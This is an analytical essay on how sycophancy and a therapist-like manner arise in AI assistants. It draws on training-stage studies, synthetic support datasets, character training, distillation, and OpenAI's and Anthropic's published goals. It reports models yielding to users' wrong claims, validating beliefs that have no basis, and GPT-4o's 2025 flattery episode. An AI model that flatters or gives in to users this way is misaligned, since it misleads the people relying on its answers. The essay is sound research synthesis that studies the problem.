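The average of 2.95 points applies only to values that the researchers chose because they expected them to cause problems. They also tried 20 values picked at random, and some of those raised inappropriate agreement while others lowered it. Naming a kind quality in a rubric doesn't reliably produce a sycophantic model, but it can when the rubric defines that quality as agreement. Claude Opus wrote some rubrics that way without being asked.

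If this happened at a company, supportiveness would be a trait the company had specified, and agreeing with users' mistakes would be a side effect. Anyone who read the rubric could have predicted that side effect, though, so the case for calling it unintended depends partly on whether anyone did predict it. The experiment is also more closely related to therapeutic speech than its main measure suggests. When the researchers examined the 50 values most likely to cause trouble, the most common form of sycophancy was emotional validation, which was present for 86% of them. But the 2.95 points measure whether a model let a bad claim stand, regardless of how comforting its wording was.

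### Training on people's choices

A developer can also train a model on human choices without specifying any quality, such as warmth. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used choices from PRISM, one of the collections in which preferred answers to personal questions contained more emotional validation. PRISM's 1,500 participants had rated short answers from 21 models in 2023. Kirk and colleagues used those ratings to train Llama 3.1 8B by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely without a separate reward model. One version learned from all the participants' ratings together, and another also learned each participant's tastes.

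Two years later, 530 of the participants returned. They talked to both versions, to the untouched Llama, and to a Llama whose prompt described them, without knowing which was which. GPT-5.4 scored the conversations for several traits from 1 to 10. The last column shows how many points higher, out of 100, people rated a conversation for each extra point of a trait, with length and the other traits held constant.

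| Trait | Change after preference training | Rating per extra point |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | +2.25 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | +1.11 |
| Specificity | +0.46 | +4.88 |

Preference training therefore raised sycophancy and relationship-seeking, and people gave higher ratings to conversations with more of either. Specificity raised ratings more than the two combined. Multiplying the two columns gives 2.2 points for specificity, 1.1 for sycophancy and 0.7 for relationship-seeking, while participants rated the trained models 4 to 6 points above the original. The estimate is rough because nobody varied one trait at a time. The trained models also wrote longer answers, which people liked.

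Neither trait was a stated aim of the training. A company that wanted only a model its users preferred could get a more flattering and more intimate one this way, but not necessarily one that sounds like a therapist, because relationship-seeking includes acting as the user's peer and claiming shared experiences, which counsellors mostly avoid. One of the four topics was the participants' emotional wellbeing, which the 2023 collection had not covered, and people preferred the trained models there too.

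### One model, stage by stage

These experiments show what certain kinds of training can do, but not which stage of ordinary training introduces a habit. Comparing different finished models doesn't show this either. If Qwen reassures people more than Llama does, the reason could be its web text, its size, its training examples or its raters. Comparing successive saved versions of one model, called checkpoints, is more informative because any difference between them must come from the training in between. But a stage usually introduces new data and a new method together, so the comparison shows when a habit appeared, not which of the two caused it.

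Few developers release their intermediate checkpoints. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, releases them for OLMo 3 and for Tülu 3, which it trained from the base version of Llama 3.1. After pretraining, both models generally learn to imitate example answers, then go through DPO, and then reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems.

**Stock phrases** took shape during the imitation stage in OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, and the two models' habits differed more by the end of reinforcement learning. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured this by having a language model flag answers that begin with a formula like "That's a great question" or end with one like "I hope this helps".

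The same study compared 18 finished models. Two answers from the same model differed in whether they began with a stock phrase in 7% of pairs, while answers from different models differed in 32%. Developers presumably train on much of the same web text, so this difference between models probably comes more from their later training. However, the study counted pleasantries rather than counselling language, and the model that flagged the phrases wasn't given "That sounds really hard" as an example.

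**Giving in to the user** has a longer history. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five model families, including Tülu 3 and the older OLMo 2. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a claim such as "I think the answer is B", and measured how far the claim moved the model's probabilities. For a correct answer and the wrong one that the user suggests:

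`lead = log P(correct) − log P(suggested)`

`push = lead without the claim − lead with the claim`

Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 80% and the suggested one 10%, a lead of 2.1 (the natural log of 80/10). The claim changes these to 50% and 30%, a push of 1.6 that cuts the lead to 0.5, but the model still answers correctly. A less certain model that started at 40% and 30% would have a lead of only 0.3, so the same push would change its answer. Counting changed answers would make the second model look more sycophantic, although the claim influenced both equally. Post-training tends to make models more certain, which helps explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether it increases sycophancy.

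By this measure, every base model already deferred to claims in the question, and more to a professor's than to those of someone who is usually wrong. But when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their answers. Every post-trained checkpoint changed its answer more often than its base did, even when the two had been equally confident. If the user named another answer, most post-trained models gave up high-confidence answers about as often as low-confidence ones.

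*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) tested far more checkpoints, 741 from 30 model lineages, and found that most models give in to disagreement even before post-training. Huang and Cai used short moral stories, wrote the model's first verdict for it and then had the user disagree. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because defending someone else's verdict against a rival opinion is a different task from defending one's own answer against a bare objection.

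A "base model" may also have seen a fair amount of assistant-like text. OLMo 3 7B's developers added data that included instructions late in pretraining. Before that, the model was 24 percentage points more likely to drop its verdict after an opposing opinion than after a neutral remark. Within 2,000 training steps of the change, the gap was 59 points. The jump appears when the conversation has plain "User" and "Assistant" labels; the early checkpoints did not follow the task well enough in the official chat format to be tested that way. Even so, a therapeutic manner in a recent base model would not have to come from human writing.

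How much a model gives in and where it gives in had different origins. In one story, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. When the user opposed the model's verdict on this, the chance of a reversal rose from 49% to 60% in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and from 12% to 94% in Hermes 3, which another developer trained from the same base.

Huang and Cai then tried to predict which stories a finished model would give in on, after accounting for its answers without pressure. For Tülu 3 8B, using its own post-DPO checkpoint as a predictor removed 85% of the remaining error, compared with only 19% for a differently trained model from the same base.

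| Stage in OLMo and Tülu | What the studies found |
|---|---|
| Base | Defers to claims in the question; often gives in on moral verdicts |
| Imitation | Stock openings and closings take shape; part of the pattern of where the model gives in is set |
| Preference (DPO) | Most of that pattern is set |
| Reinforcement | The pattern usually changes little; differences in stock phrases grow |

Therapeutic speech might develop in a similar way. A model could learn how to comfort people in pretraining, and learn in post-training when to do it. That would fit the evidence from base models, which contain therapists among many other characters, and it would mean that spillover comes from the later stages. But this is only a guess, because giving in to a user is different from consoling one. The OLMo 3 checkpoints are public, so researchers could test each one for spillover, but nobody appears to have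 published such a test.

### From open models to commercial assistants

Most of these experiments used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o is the main exception, and its warm version made more mistakes too. But Ibrahim and colleagues briefly trained finished models to imitate warm replies, whereas a company can mix warm examples with others that reward accuracy and adjust the balance until the model is both warm and accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that more sophisticated training methods might do better, but also note that their own examples were ordinary conversations and that companies building AI companions may train on far more intimate ones.

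The reinforcement stage differs even more. In OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, it mainly rewards answers that a program can check, which does little to encourage or discourage consoling answers. OpenAI's recipe for GPT-4o also rewarded answers that users liked. If that kind of reward shapes an assistant's manner, much of the effect would be absent from the open checkpoints.

Ibrahim and colleagues can call the extra errors unintended because they wrote the instructions themselves. But a validating sentence from ChatGPT or Claude could reflect a trait their developers specified or be a side effect, and experiments on Llama can't show which.

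## Training text written by models

ChatGPT or Claude could also have picked up such a sentence from an earlier assistant. Developers train models on synthetic data because it is quick and cheap to produce, but a model trained on it also learns its manner. Ibrahim and colleagues, for example, trained models on warm answers from GPT-4o, and those models adopted the same warm manner.

### Support conversations written to order

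Before ChatGPT, researchers had people write supportive conversations, and they still use two English collections from that time, EmpatheticDialogues (2019) and ESConv (2021). For ESConv, Liu, Zheng and colleagues trained crowdworkers in strategies adapted from the psychologist Clara Hill's theory of helping skills (*Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems*, 2021). Only 425 of 5,449 applicants passed. Before each message, the supporter had to choose a strategy, such as restating the problem, describing the other person's feelings or telling a similar story of their own. ESConv contains little correction by design, because the researchers left out a skill Hill calls challenging, in which the helper points out a contradiction or an irrational belief. They left it out because it usually takes professional experience.

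The human supporters still didn't validate all the time. Pang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *I Understand How You Feel*, labelled about 3,000 replies from each collection by hand and found validation in 42% of those from EmpatheticDialogues and 23% of those from ESConv. They also tested two small models on whether the next reply in English and Japanese conversations should be validating. The published figures imply that Llama 3.1 8B chose validation about 90% of the time and GPT-4.1 nano about 69%. By labels that came mostly from a classifier, 36% of the replies people wrote were validating. If models like these write training conversations, they will probably include more validation than people would.

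Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Building Emotional Support Chatbots in the Era of LLMs*, used ChatGPT to produce ExTES, a collection of 11,177 conversations, for about $210. They prepared 87 example conversations and had ChatGPT write both sides of about a thousand new ones. Those new conversations served as the examples for the rest, so most of the collection is modeled on ChatGPT's own writing. Fewer than 10% of the conversations needed correction by hand.

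The prompt lists 15 support techniques, each with a short instruction such as "Acknowledge and validate the person's emotions without judgment." ChatGPT also had to label each reply with the technique it used. In one conversation, a user complains that a roommate leaves the kitchen in a mess.

| Technique in the prompt | What ChatGPT wrote under that label |
|---|---|
| Reflective statements: repeat or rephrase what the person said | "That sounds really irritating." |
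| Normalize experiences: explain that a reaction is common | "It's completely normal to have disagreements or conflicts with roommates." |
| Affirmation: encourage the person | "I believe in your ability to handle this situation maturely." |

In ExTES, 20% of the labels are for emotional validation, 17% for affirmation and 15% for reflective statements, but only 3% are for asking the user to clarify something. The prompt doesn't mention telling stories about oneself, although supporters in ESConv often told them.

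Students who talked to chatbots trained on each collection found the ExTES chatbot more comforting in 49% of comparisons and the ESConv chatbot more comforting in 14%. ExTES is about ten times larger, which may explain some of the difference. Either way, someone building a support chatbot has good reason to choose the synthetic text.

In *Right Destination, Wrong Journey*, Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) used one set of labels to compare ESConv with newer collections, including some they generated. The table gives the share of the supporter's turns.

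| Collection | Writer | Reassurance | Suggestions | Questions | Own experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESConv | People | 20.0% | 14.5% | 23.8% | 11.9% |
| SimPsyDial | GPT-4 | 17.1% | 49.0% | 17.6% | 0.1% |
| CACTUS | GPT-4o | 25.2% | 32.5% | 26.2% | 0.0% |
| PsychEval | GPT-5 | 2.0% | 46.6% | 47.4% | 0.1% |
| Gong and colleagues' main set | Several models | 50.1% | 17.9% | 14.1% | 1.8% |

The prompts seem to explain much of the variation in reassurance. Gong and colleagues' prompt stressed validation, and half the turns in their main set are reassuring. But when they asked GPT-4o for a more even mix of techniques, the two it had used most still made up 78.5% of turns, down from 79.8%.

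In ESConv, the emotion in a supporter's message also helped predict how the other person would feel next. That link was weaker in all eight synthetic collections. If a model were trained to imitate them, its training data would contain a lot of reassurance but few signs of when it helps, which might encourage spillover. Gong and colleagues did not train a model to test this.

Researchers made these collections for specialised support chatbots, which are designed to talk like therapists. None of these papers reports that a general-purpose assistant was trained on one.

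### A character the model writes for itself

In 2022, Anthropic introduced a method called Constitutional AI. The model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a written principle and revises it. The developer then trains the model on the revision. In a second stage, a model judges which of two answers better follows the principles, and its choices replace those of human raters in reinforcement learning.

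Suppose the principle is to give the more caring answer, and the model has drafted "The dough needed longer to rise." The model might criticise the draft as curt and add "It's so disappointing when a loaf doesn't turn out." As with a judge rubric, the added wording comes from the model, not the principle.

Anthropic uses a version of this method to give Claude its character, but it has not disclosed the full details. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, therefore built a public version. They trained 11 characters, including a sarcastic one and a poetic one, into small models from Meta, Alibaba and Google. Each character took three steps:

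1. The researchers wrote a constitution of about ten statements in the first person, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".
2. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, read the constitution and answered a set of prompts in character. The small model answered the same prompts without seeing the constitution. Direct preference optimisation then made the larger model's answers more likely and the small model's own answers less likely.
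3. The small model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and then trained on them by imitation.

In the last step, a model can add details to its character that nobody wrote down. A Llama model trained to be nonchalant wrote a biography of itself in which "Llama" stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". Another, trained to put the flourishing of humanity first, discussed with itself the line between "supportive engagement and clinical therapy".

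The "loving" character is the closest to a therapist. Maiya and colleagues describe it as "validating feelings and offering kind, hopeful support". When a user asked where to buy steroids, the original Llama refused in one short sentence. The loving Llama wrote "I'd like to gently suggest exploring healthier approaches", although the user had expressed no distress. This is weak evidence of spillover, because the training prompts included general questions, which the larger model had also answered in character.

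To measure character, the researchers gave a model two traits from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive". The model had to adopt one without naming it, and a grading model judged which it had chosen. The researchers used 25,000 such choices to rank the traits by each model's preference. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution.

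After training, models from three companies thus tended towards much the same manner. But they shared both a constitution and a teacher, so the experiment can't show which of the two made them alike. The teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, was also the grader, so the grades may have favoured its own version of each trait.

Maiya and colleagues also tested how well a character lasts. The original model answered a question in its usual style, and the trained model then had to respond to "Tell me more". A classifier tried to identify the character from this second answer. For Llama, it scored 0.95 (where 1 is perfect) after all three training steps, but 0.79 if training had stopped after the second. The other two models improved as well. The text the models wrote about themselves apparently helped the character last, although these models had also had more training.

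### Answers copied from other assistants

A developer also needs examples of good answers on subjects such as tax, code and baking. Collecting them from an existing assistant, which researchers call distillation, is much cheaper than paying people to write them. The new model may then learn the older one's manner, even if neither developer gave any thought to comforting users.

*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model's style depended much more on its training examples than on its base model. When the researchers trained two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on the same ChatGPT dialogues, a classifier's accuracy in telling their answers apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%. They also trained copies of a single base model, Qwen 2.5 7B, on answers by either Llama or Gemma, and a classifier could tell these two copies apart 98.9% of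 the time.

Later training doesn't necessarily remove the inherited style. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces SCOUT, a method for identifying which model a student model learned from, using only the models' answers. SCOUT replaces each word with a tag for its part of speech and counts sequences of three to five tags. "That sounds really hard" and "This looks quite expensive" would probably give the same sequence, so SCOUT detects habits of sentence structure and can't recognise therapeutic speech as such.

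SCOUT also allows for the fact that some models write in a way that resembles everyone else's. For each candidate teacher, it calculates roughly

`score = (student's distance − other candidates' average distance) / spread`

where a low score suggests a teacher. Suppose a student's distance from model A is 0.30 and its distance from model B is 0.28. The other candidates are on average 0.40 from A and 0.29 from B, and the spread is 0.05 for both. The scores are −2 for A and −0.2 for B. The student is slightly closer to B, but so is everyone else, and A is the more likely teacher.

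DeepSeek trained two of Alibaba's Qwen models on answers from its own R1, and other groups trained the resulting models further, producing 12 public descendants, ten of them without any more text from R1. Jang and colleagues applied SCOUT to these models, and it picked R1 out of ten candidates for all 12 descendants, both on mathematics and on ordinary conversation. In a separate check on 13 models with public training histories, the teacher's patterns appeared as soon as the student had been trained on its answers, and they were still detectable after preference training and reinforcement learning. This fits Qiu and colleagues' finding that stock phrases in OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 developed during imitation training.

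Copying across companies is also well documented among open models. Jang and colleagues note that OLMo 2 was trained on answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and that Dream-7B's instruction data included answers from GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. SCOUT found traces of both models in Dream-7B. OpenAI and Anthropic now prohibit using their models' answers to train competing models, and both have reported attempts to collect answers for that purpose.

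None of these studies measured therapeutic speech. A student could copy its teacher's sentence structure and formatting without copying its habit of consoling people, though there is no obvious reason why that habit would be an exception. The effect also depends on which assistant wrote the examples, and the early ChatGPT answers that Shi and colleagues used made models less empathetic. Using several teachers may weaken any inherited habits, since *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) found that synthetic data from a variety of models helps keep a student's writing varied.

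### Why different families might sound alike

GPT, Llama and Qwen models mostly followed the same template when they comforted people. They may have learned it from each other's text, but similar raters, similar written goals or the same web pages could also have produced it.

*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* trained a classifier to recognise five models and then tested it on answers from a sixth. Because the classifier could only choose among those five, the test shows which models have similar styles but can't show which model copied which. The classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT, and it tended to do the same with Claude's and Gemini's. When ChatGPT was the sixth model, the classifier attributed 55.9% of its answers to Phi-4, a small Microsoft model trained on a lot of synthetic text, though ChatGPT is very unlikely to have learned its style from Phi-4.

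Copying also can't explain where the manner began, because some assistant had to acquire it first. An assistant's answers reflect its raters' tastes and its developer's goals, so a company that trains on those answers takes on some of both. Synthetic data is therefore best understood as a way for the manner to spread. It probably explains much of the resemblance between open models and the assistants whose answers they are known to have been trained on. At the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, raters and written goals could have produced the same manner independently.

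Shared pretraining text may matter less. In the same study, a classifier identified base models with 87.3% accuracy and finished assistants with 96.3%, so post-training seems to make models' general styles more distinct. Comforting replies could be an exception if base models already write them similarly and post-training doesn't change them.

Researchers could separate the explanations by training several base models and changing one ingredient at a time. Ideally, the base models would be trained only on web text written before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. After each stage, the researchers would count validating phrases in answers to upset users and to plain questions.

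| Possible cause | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | Who wrote the examples: people, a warm assistant or a terse one | Models validate as much as the writer of their examples did |
| Rater tastes | Which group of raters chose between the answers | Validation increases after preference training, even if people wrote the examples |
| Written goals | Whether the constitution mentions care, with the same teacher | Validation increases only when it does |
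| Pretraining text | Nothing: test the base models in the role of a helper | They already validate about as often as finished assistants |

Testing two versions of each of the first three ingredients would require eight models per base model, or 24 for three base models. Maiya and colleagues trained 33, so a university could afford this. Even just adding a second teacher with the same constitution to their experiment would help separate the effect of the goals from that of the teacher's style.

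Such an experiment would show what can cause the resemblance, but explaining a particular commercial assistant's style would also require its training records. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have not published a full breakdown of the text used to post-train ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, so outsiders don't know how much of it came from models or which ones. In its account of the goblins, OpenAI acknowledged reusing some of its models' outputs. Meta and Alibaba let anyone download Llama and Qwen models but don't release all the text used to train them. Companies have been much more open about their written goals.

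## What developers wrote that they wanted

A developer's published goals are the most direct evidence of what it wanted from its assistant. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a long document setting out such goals, and Microsoft published one in September 2026, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's documents show that it wanted ChatGPT to be warm, within limits, and that in 2025 it deliberately trained the model to support people in distress. The documents are much less specific about which words the model should use.

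### Warmth, within limits

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (February 2025) describes the assistant's default style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful", which sounds like a request for a therapist's manner, but it ranks style near the bottom of its levels of authority. Nobody can override a root-level rule in a conversation. Users can override a user-level default only by saying so, but a hint is enough to override a guideline. For example, if a user asks the assistant to talk like a realistic pirate, the guideline against swearing no longer applies, even though the user never mentioned swearing.

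OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) treats tone as a matter for guidelines and describes the desired default as direct, with "context-appropriate warmth and professionalism". A baker who sends a terse question about dough has arguably hinted that a terse answer is wanted, so consolation would be hard to defend as appropriate to the context.

OpenAI also recognised that its rules "Be warm" and "Do not lie" could conflict. It decided that the assistant should be polite but should not tell white lies that amount to sycophancy and work against the user's interest. For example, the assistant should not tell a baker who didn't let the dough rise long enough that they did nothing wrong.

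OpenAI rewrote the Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need to use judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation. The new version has five core values, including care, and drops most of the detailed guidance on style. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), citing the changelog, reports that style should now depend more on users' preferences. ChatGPT users can already set the assistant's warmth in a menu.

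OpenAI defines "care" in practical terms. According to Newsroom America's summary, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it means attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following social and professional norms, and doing reliable work. By that definition, a correct answer about bread would count as care even if it expressed no sympathy.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions and found that OpenAI had removed material on kindness and the instructions to "love humanity" and "be curious", which used to have their own user-level sections. He thinks this was a mistake, because loving humanity is not a matter of style. The deletion mainly makes it harder to tell whether OpenAI intended how later models talk. A future GPT model that consoles people unprompted may have learned to do so under goals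 that OpenAI has since withdrawn.

### Anthropic and the automatic referral

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution, which puts more emphasis on character and virtue. Anthropic says the constitution directly shapes Claude's behaviour but warns that Claude's answers may not always live up to it.

Anthropic used "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics" as an example of a rigid training rule that can backfire, The Decoder reported. Marks and colleagues' account of how training shapes an assistant's character suggests one way this could happen. A person who recommends a therapist to everyone who mentions a bad day may be mainly protecting themselves, and a model trained to do the same might learn that self-protective attitude along with the sentence.

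Anthropic objected to automatic referrals to professional help, not to all referrals. OpenAI similarly wants ChatGPT to suggest professional help "when appropriate". If either company's assistant sends a mildly annoyed user to a therapist, the company's written goals are evidence that it didn't want this.

### Training for distress

OpenAI was far more specific about users in distress. On 3 October 2025, it updated GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, to recognise distress better, calm conversations and direct people to support outside the chat. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the work, which covered psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance on the assistant.

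OpenAI has a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them, all psychiatrists, psychologists or primary care practitioners, did at least one of four jobs: writing ideal answers to prompts about mental health, analysing the model's answers, rating the safety of answers from different models, or advising on the general approach. OpenAI doesn't say how many did each job, so the number who wrote answers for the model to learn from may be far lower than 170.

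OpenAI also wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing the features of sensitive conversations and of ideal and undesired answers. Outside experts reviewed its definitions and policies. OpenAI then used the guides to teach the model and to track its performance before and after release. The conduct in these guides is therefore a fully specified trait.

Two sample answers show what it wanted. In one, a user believes that aircraft are targeting them and stealing their thoughts. The model thanks the user for describing their feelings, observes that they are scared and stressed, and states plainly that no aircraft can take or insert thoughts. It adds that people can feel targeted when they are anxious. It then offers a grounding exercise, suggests contacting a professional, a friend or a crisis line, tells the user that nobody is judging them, and asks which part is the most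 frightening.

In the other conversation, a user prefers talking to AIs over real people. The model says it is glad the user enjoys their chats and is there to add to human company, not replace it. It then asks what makes talking to it easier. A counsellor might well ask that, but the question also keeps the user talking to the model.

The table compares these answers with what OpenAI wrote in its account of the programme and its announcements about the Spec.

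| Component | In OpenAI's written aims | In the sample answers |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | Requested, but limited by context and honesty | Present in both |
| Noticing distress | Requested, including indirect signs of suicide risk | The model names the user's fear and stress |
| Validation | Requested for feelings, discouraged for ungrounded beliefs | The model treats the fear as understandable and rejects the belief |
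| Paraphrasing | Not mentioned | The model restates that the user is stressed |
| Reassurance | Requested only loosely, as "supportive and grounding" language | The model says nobody is judging the user |
| Referral to professionals | Requested when appropriate | The model suggests a professional, a doctor or a crisis line |
| Open questions | Not mentioned | Both answers contain one |

The clearest instruction here is to treat users' feelings differently from their beliefs. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* summarise this as acknowledging feelings without reinforcing inaccurate or potentially harmful ideas. Rogers made much the same distinction between acceptance and approval, and the warm models trained by Ibrahim and colleagues often failed to maintain it.

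OpenAI made some limits on comforting users harder to override than the comforting tone itself. In October 2025, it added a root-level section to the Spec called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. Users and developers cannot switch this section off, though they can easily change the assistant's tone. In December, the company added principles for users aged 13 to 17. When a teenager seems to be at risk, the model should encourage them to involve parents, other trusted adults or professionals, and make clear that AI cannot replace real-world care.

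The sample answers are also better evidence about wording than the principles are. OpenAI wrote in 2026 that tone and style are hard to convey in prose, and that examples in the Spec should try to demonstrate them. But it presented the two answers as examples of what the improved model writes, not as texts by clinicians, so the model may have produced some of the phrasing and OpenAI may have approved it afterwards.

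### What the numbers measure

OpenAI published estimates of how many users show signs of distress, along with three kinds of evidence that the model had improved.

| | Psychosis or mania | Self-harm and suicide | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users with possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages with possible signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Estimated fall in answers that don't fully follow the guides, in real use | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
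| Fall in undesired answers compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Answers that passed an automated test, August model | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Answers that passed the same test, October model | 92% | 91% | 97% |

The categories don't match exactly. For example, the suicide figure for users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thinking. The first column of real-use results covers difficult mental health conversations beyond those about psychosis and mania.

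The automated tests show the largest gains, partly because OpenAI built them from difficult cases. For mental health and emotional reliance, it chose cases in which its existing models did not yet give ideal answers. Another model would probably have scored somewhat better on those cases even if it were no better overall. The clinicians judged more than 1,800 answers and found smaller improvements, but they compared the new model with GPT-4o, not with the August version of GPT-5.

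None of these scores measures therapeutic speech. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives nearly the same results for mental health and emotional reliance but describes the test more narrowly, as checking that an answer contains nothing the company's policies disallow, so a curt answer with a crisis line number might pass. The scores are good evidence that OpenAI changed the model's behavior as it intended, but they don't show how much more validating or reassuring the model became.

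Clinicians also disagreed about which answers were desirable. They reached the same verdict 71 to 77% of the time, a level of agreement OpenAI calls fair. Tossing coins would produce agreement half the time. A written guide has to settle many of these disagreements, so the model learned OpenAI's chosen version of good care rather than a standard that all clinicians share.

The update may have made the model slightly less accurate. On a test of about 4,000 factual questions, its accuracy fell from 46% to 44%, and its rate of made-up answers rose from 49% to 52%. That resembles the loss of accuracy Ibrahim and colleagues found in their warm models. But the October model also did better on unrelated safety tests, such as those for harassment and personal data, so OpenAI had evidently changed more than how the model handled distress. Any of the changes could have caused the drop in accuracy.

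### Who the comfort was for

At most 0.09% of messages show possible signs of the three problems. The true share is probably a little lower because some messages fall into more than one category. The estimates cover only serious warning signs, so they would leave out most sad or lonely people.

OpenAI's aims went somewhat beyond emergencies. It wrote that ChatGPT can be a supportive space for people to process what they are feeling, which includes ordinary grief and worry. OpenAI therefore clearly intended validation in answers to upset users. It did not extend the programme to people who had no feelings to process, and nothing in the programme suggests that it also wanted validation in answers to practical questions, such as those about bread.

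OpenAI made the change in ChatGPT's default model, which answers questions about bread as well as messages from people in crisis. The habit could still have spread from the crisis answers to the everyday ones, as mentions of goblins did.

The instruction to notice distress could also cause spillover. OpenAI wanted the model to pay closer attention to indirect signs of suicide risk, and people who look for faint signs sometimes see them where there are none. OpenAI describes this trade-off in the systems it uses to count risky conversations, where it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of rare cases.

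Suppose that 100 messages in a million come from people in serious trouble, and that a model recognises 90 of them. If it also mistakes one ordinary message in a thousand for a sign of trouble, that adds about 1,000 false alarms, and eleven out of every twelve people it tried to comfort would have been fine. These error rates are invented, and OpenAI has not published such figures for GPT-5. A false alarm rate that low couldn't explain a manner that users notice every day. That manner would require either much cruder detection or a more general change in the model's style.

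### What a document can prove

OpenAI says a clear public target, such as its Model Spec, helps people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature". This works best when the Spec forbids the behaviour. The Spec already discouraged sycophancy when GPT-4o began flattering users in April 2025, so there is little reason to think OpenAI wanted the flattery.

A request for warmth is much weaker evidence that a developer wanted its assistant to talk like a therapist, because there are many ways to be warm. "Good luck with the next loaf" is warm, and so is "It makes sense that you feel let down". If the assistant habitually uses the second kind of sentence, its developer intended the warmth but may never have considered the wording, which could have come from raters, a judge rubric or an older model's answers.

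**Publication dates** are also weak evidence of when a developer adopted a goal. OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant on 3 October 2025 but did not publish the matching changes to the Spec until 27 October. Someone who read only the Spec would conclude that the company trained for the behaviour before adopting the goal. But OpenAI says the new wording made longstanding goals more explicit, and its training guides must have existed in some form before the 3 October update.

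Anthropic also used its constitution to train a model before publishing it. Late in 2025, a user named Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long document about its values. Amanda Askell of Anthropic soon confirmed that the company had used the document in training, and the full constitution followed in January 2026. A trait can therefore look unspecified for months because the developer hasn't published the document that describes it.

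OpenAI describes its Model Spec as partly an account of how its models already behave and partly a target, usually up to three months ahead. Some sentences in it may therefore describe habits the models already had. Outsiders can't easily tell these from new goals, because both are written as rules.

The documents also don't explain how developers used them in training. OpenAI deliberately leaves its training methods out of the Spec because they can change while the goal stays the same. It gives several reasons why its models don't yet fully match the Spec. Training may lag behind the latest version, can teach the wrong behaviour by accident and can't cover every situation. A model may also learn to give the right answers for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. For example, a model that learned to comfort grieving users might also comfort people who ask about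 baking.

Another reason to read these documents cautiously is that companies write them for several audiences. OpenAI says the Spec is mainly for people, including employees, users and policymakers, and only secondarily for the model. The legal scholar Yuval Shany welcomed the release of Anthropic's constitution but acknowledged that the company may have written it in response to coming regulation (Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*). A sentence about care can be sincere and still be included partly for regulators. But Anthropic also trains Claude on the constitution, so that sentence could affect Claude whatever the motive for including it.

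### Keeping a trait as a way of choosing it

Perhaps what a company does matters more than what it writes. If it knows that its assistant consoles people who asked for a recipe, could stop this, and releases the next version unchanged, it has in effect chosen the behaviour. People would say the same of a restaurant owner who heard every night that the music was too loud and never turned it down.

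OpenAI's practice partly supports this argument. The company can act quickly when it dislikes what a model does. It withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o within days, and in June 2025 it withdrew a version of o4-mini less than a week after release because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content. When training accidentally teaches something that conflicts with the Spec, OpenAI says it treats this as a serious bug and changes either the behaviour or the Spec, so a habit that began by accident can become official policy.

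But a model can have a trait for some time without its developer knowing. In January 2026, while adjusting how long GPT-5.2 thinks before answering, OpenAI accidentally lowered one of the settings, and it didn't restore the old level until 4 February. A slightly more soothing tone is much harder to spot than a change in thinking time, which is set by a number that engineers can look up.

A company may also know about a trait, dislike it and keep it because removing it would do more harm. The accuracy prompt in *FIGS*, for example, reduced sycophancy but also reduced deserved validation. A developer facing that choice might accept some misplaced comfort to preserve the comfort that is deserved. The developer would be responsible for the decision, but would not have wanted the misplaced comfort for its own sake.

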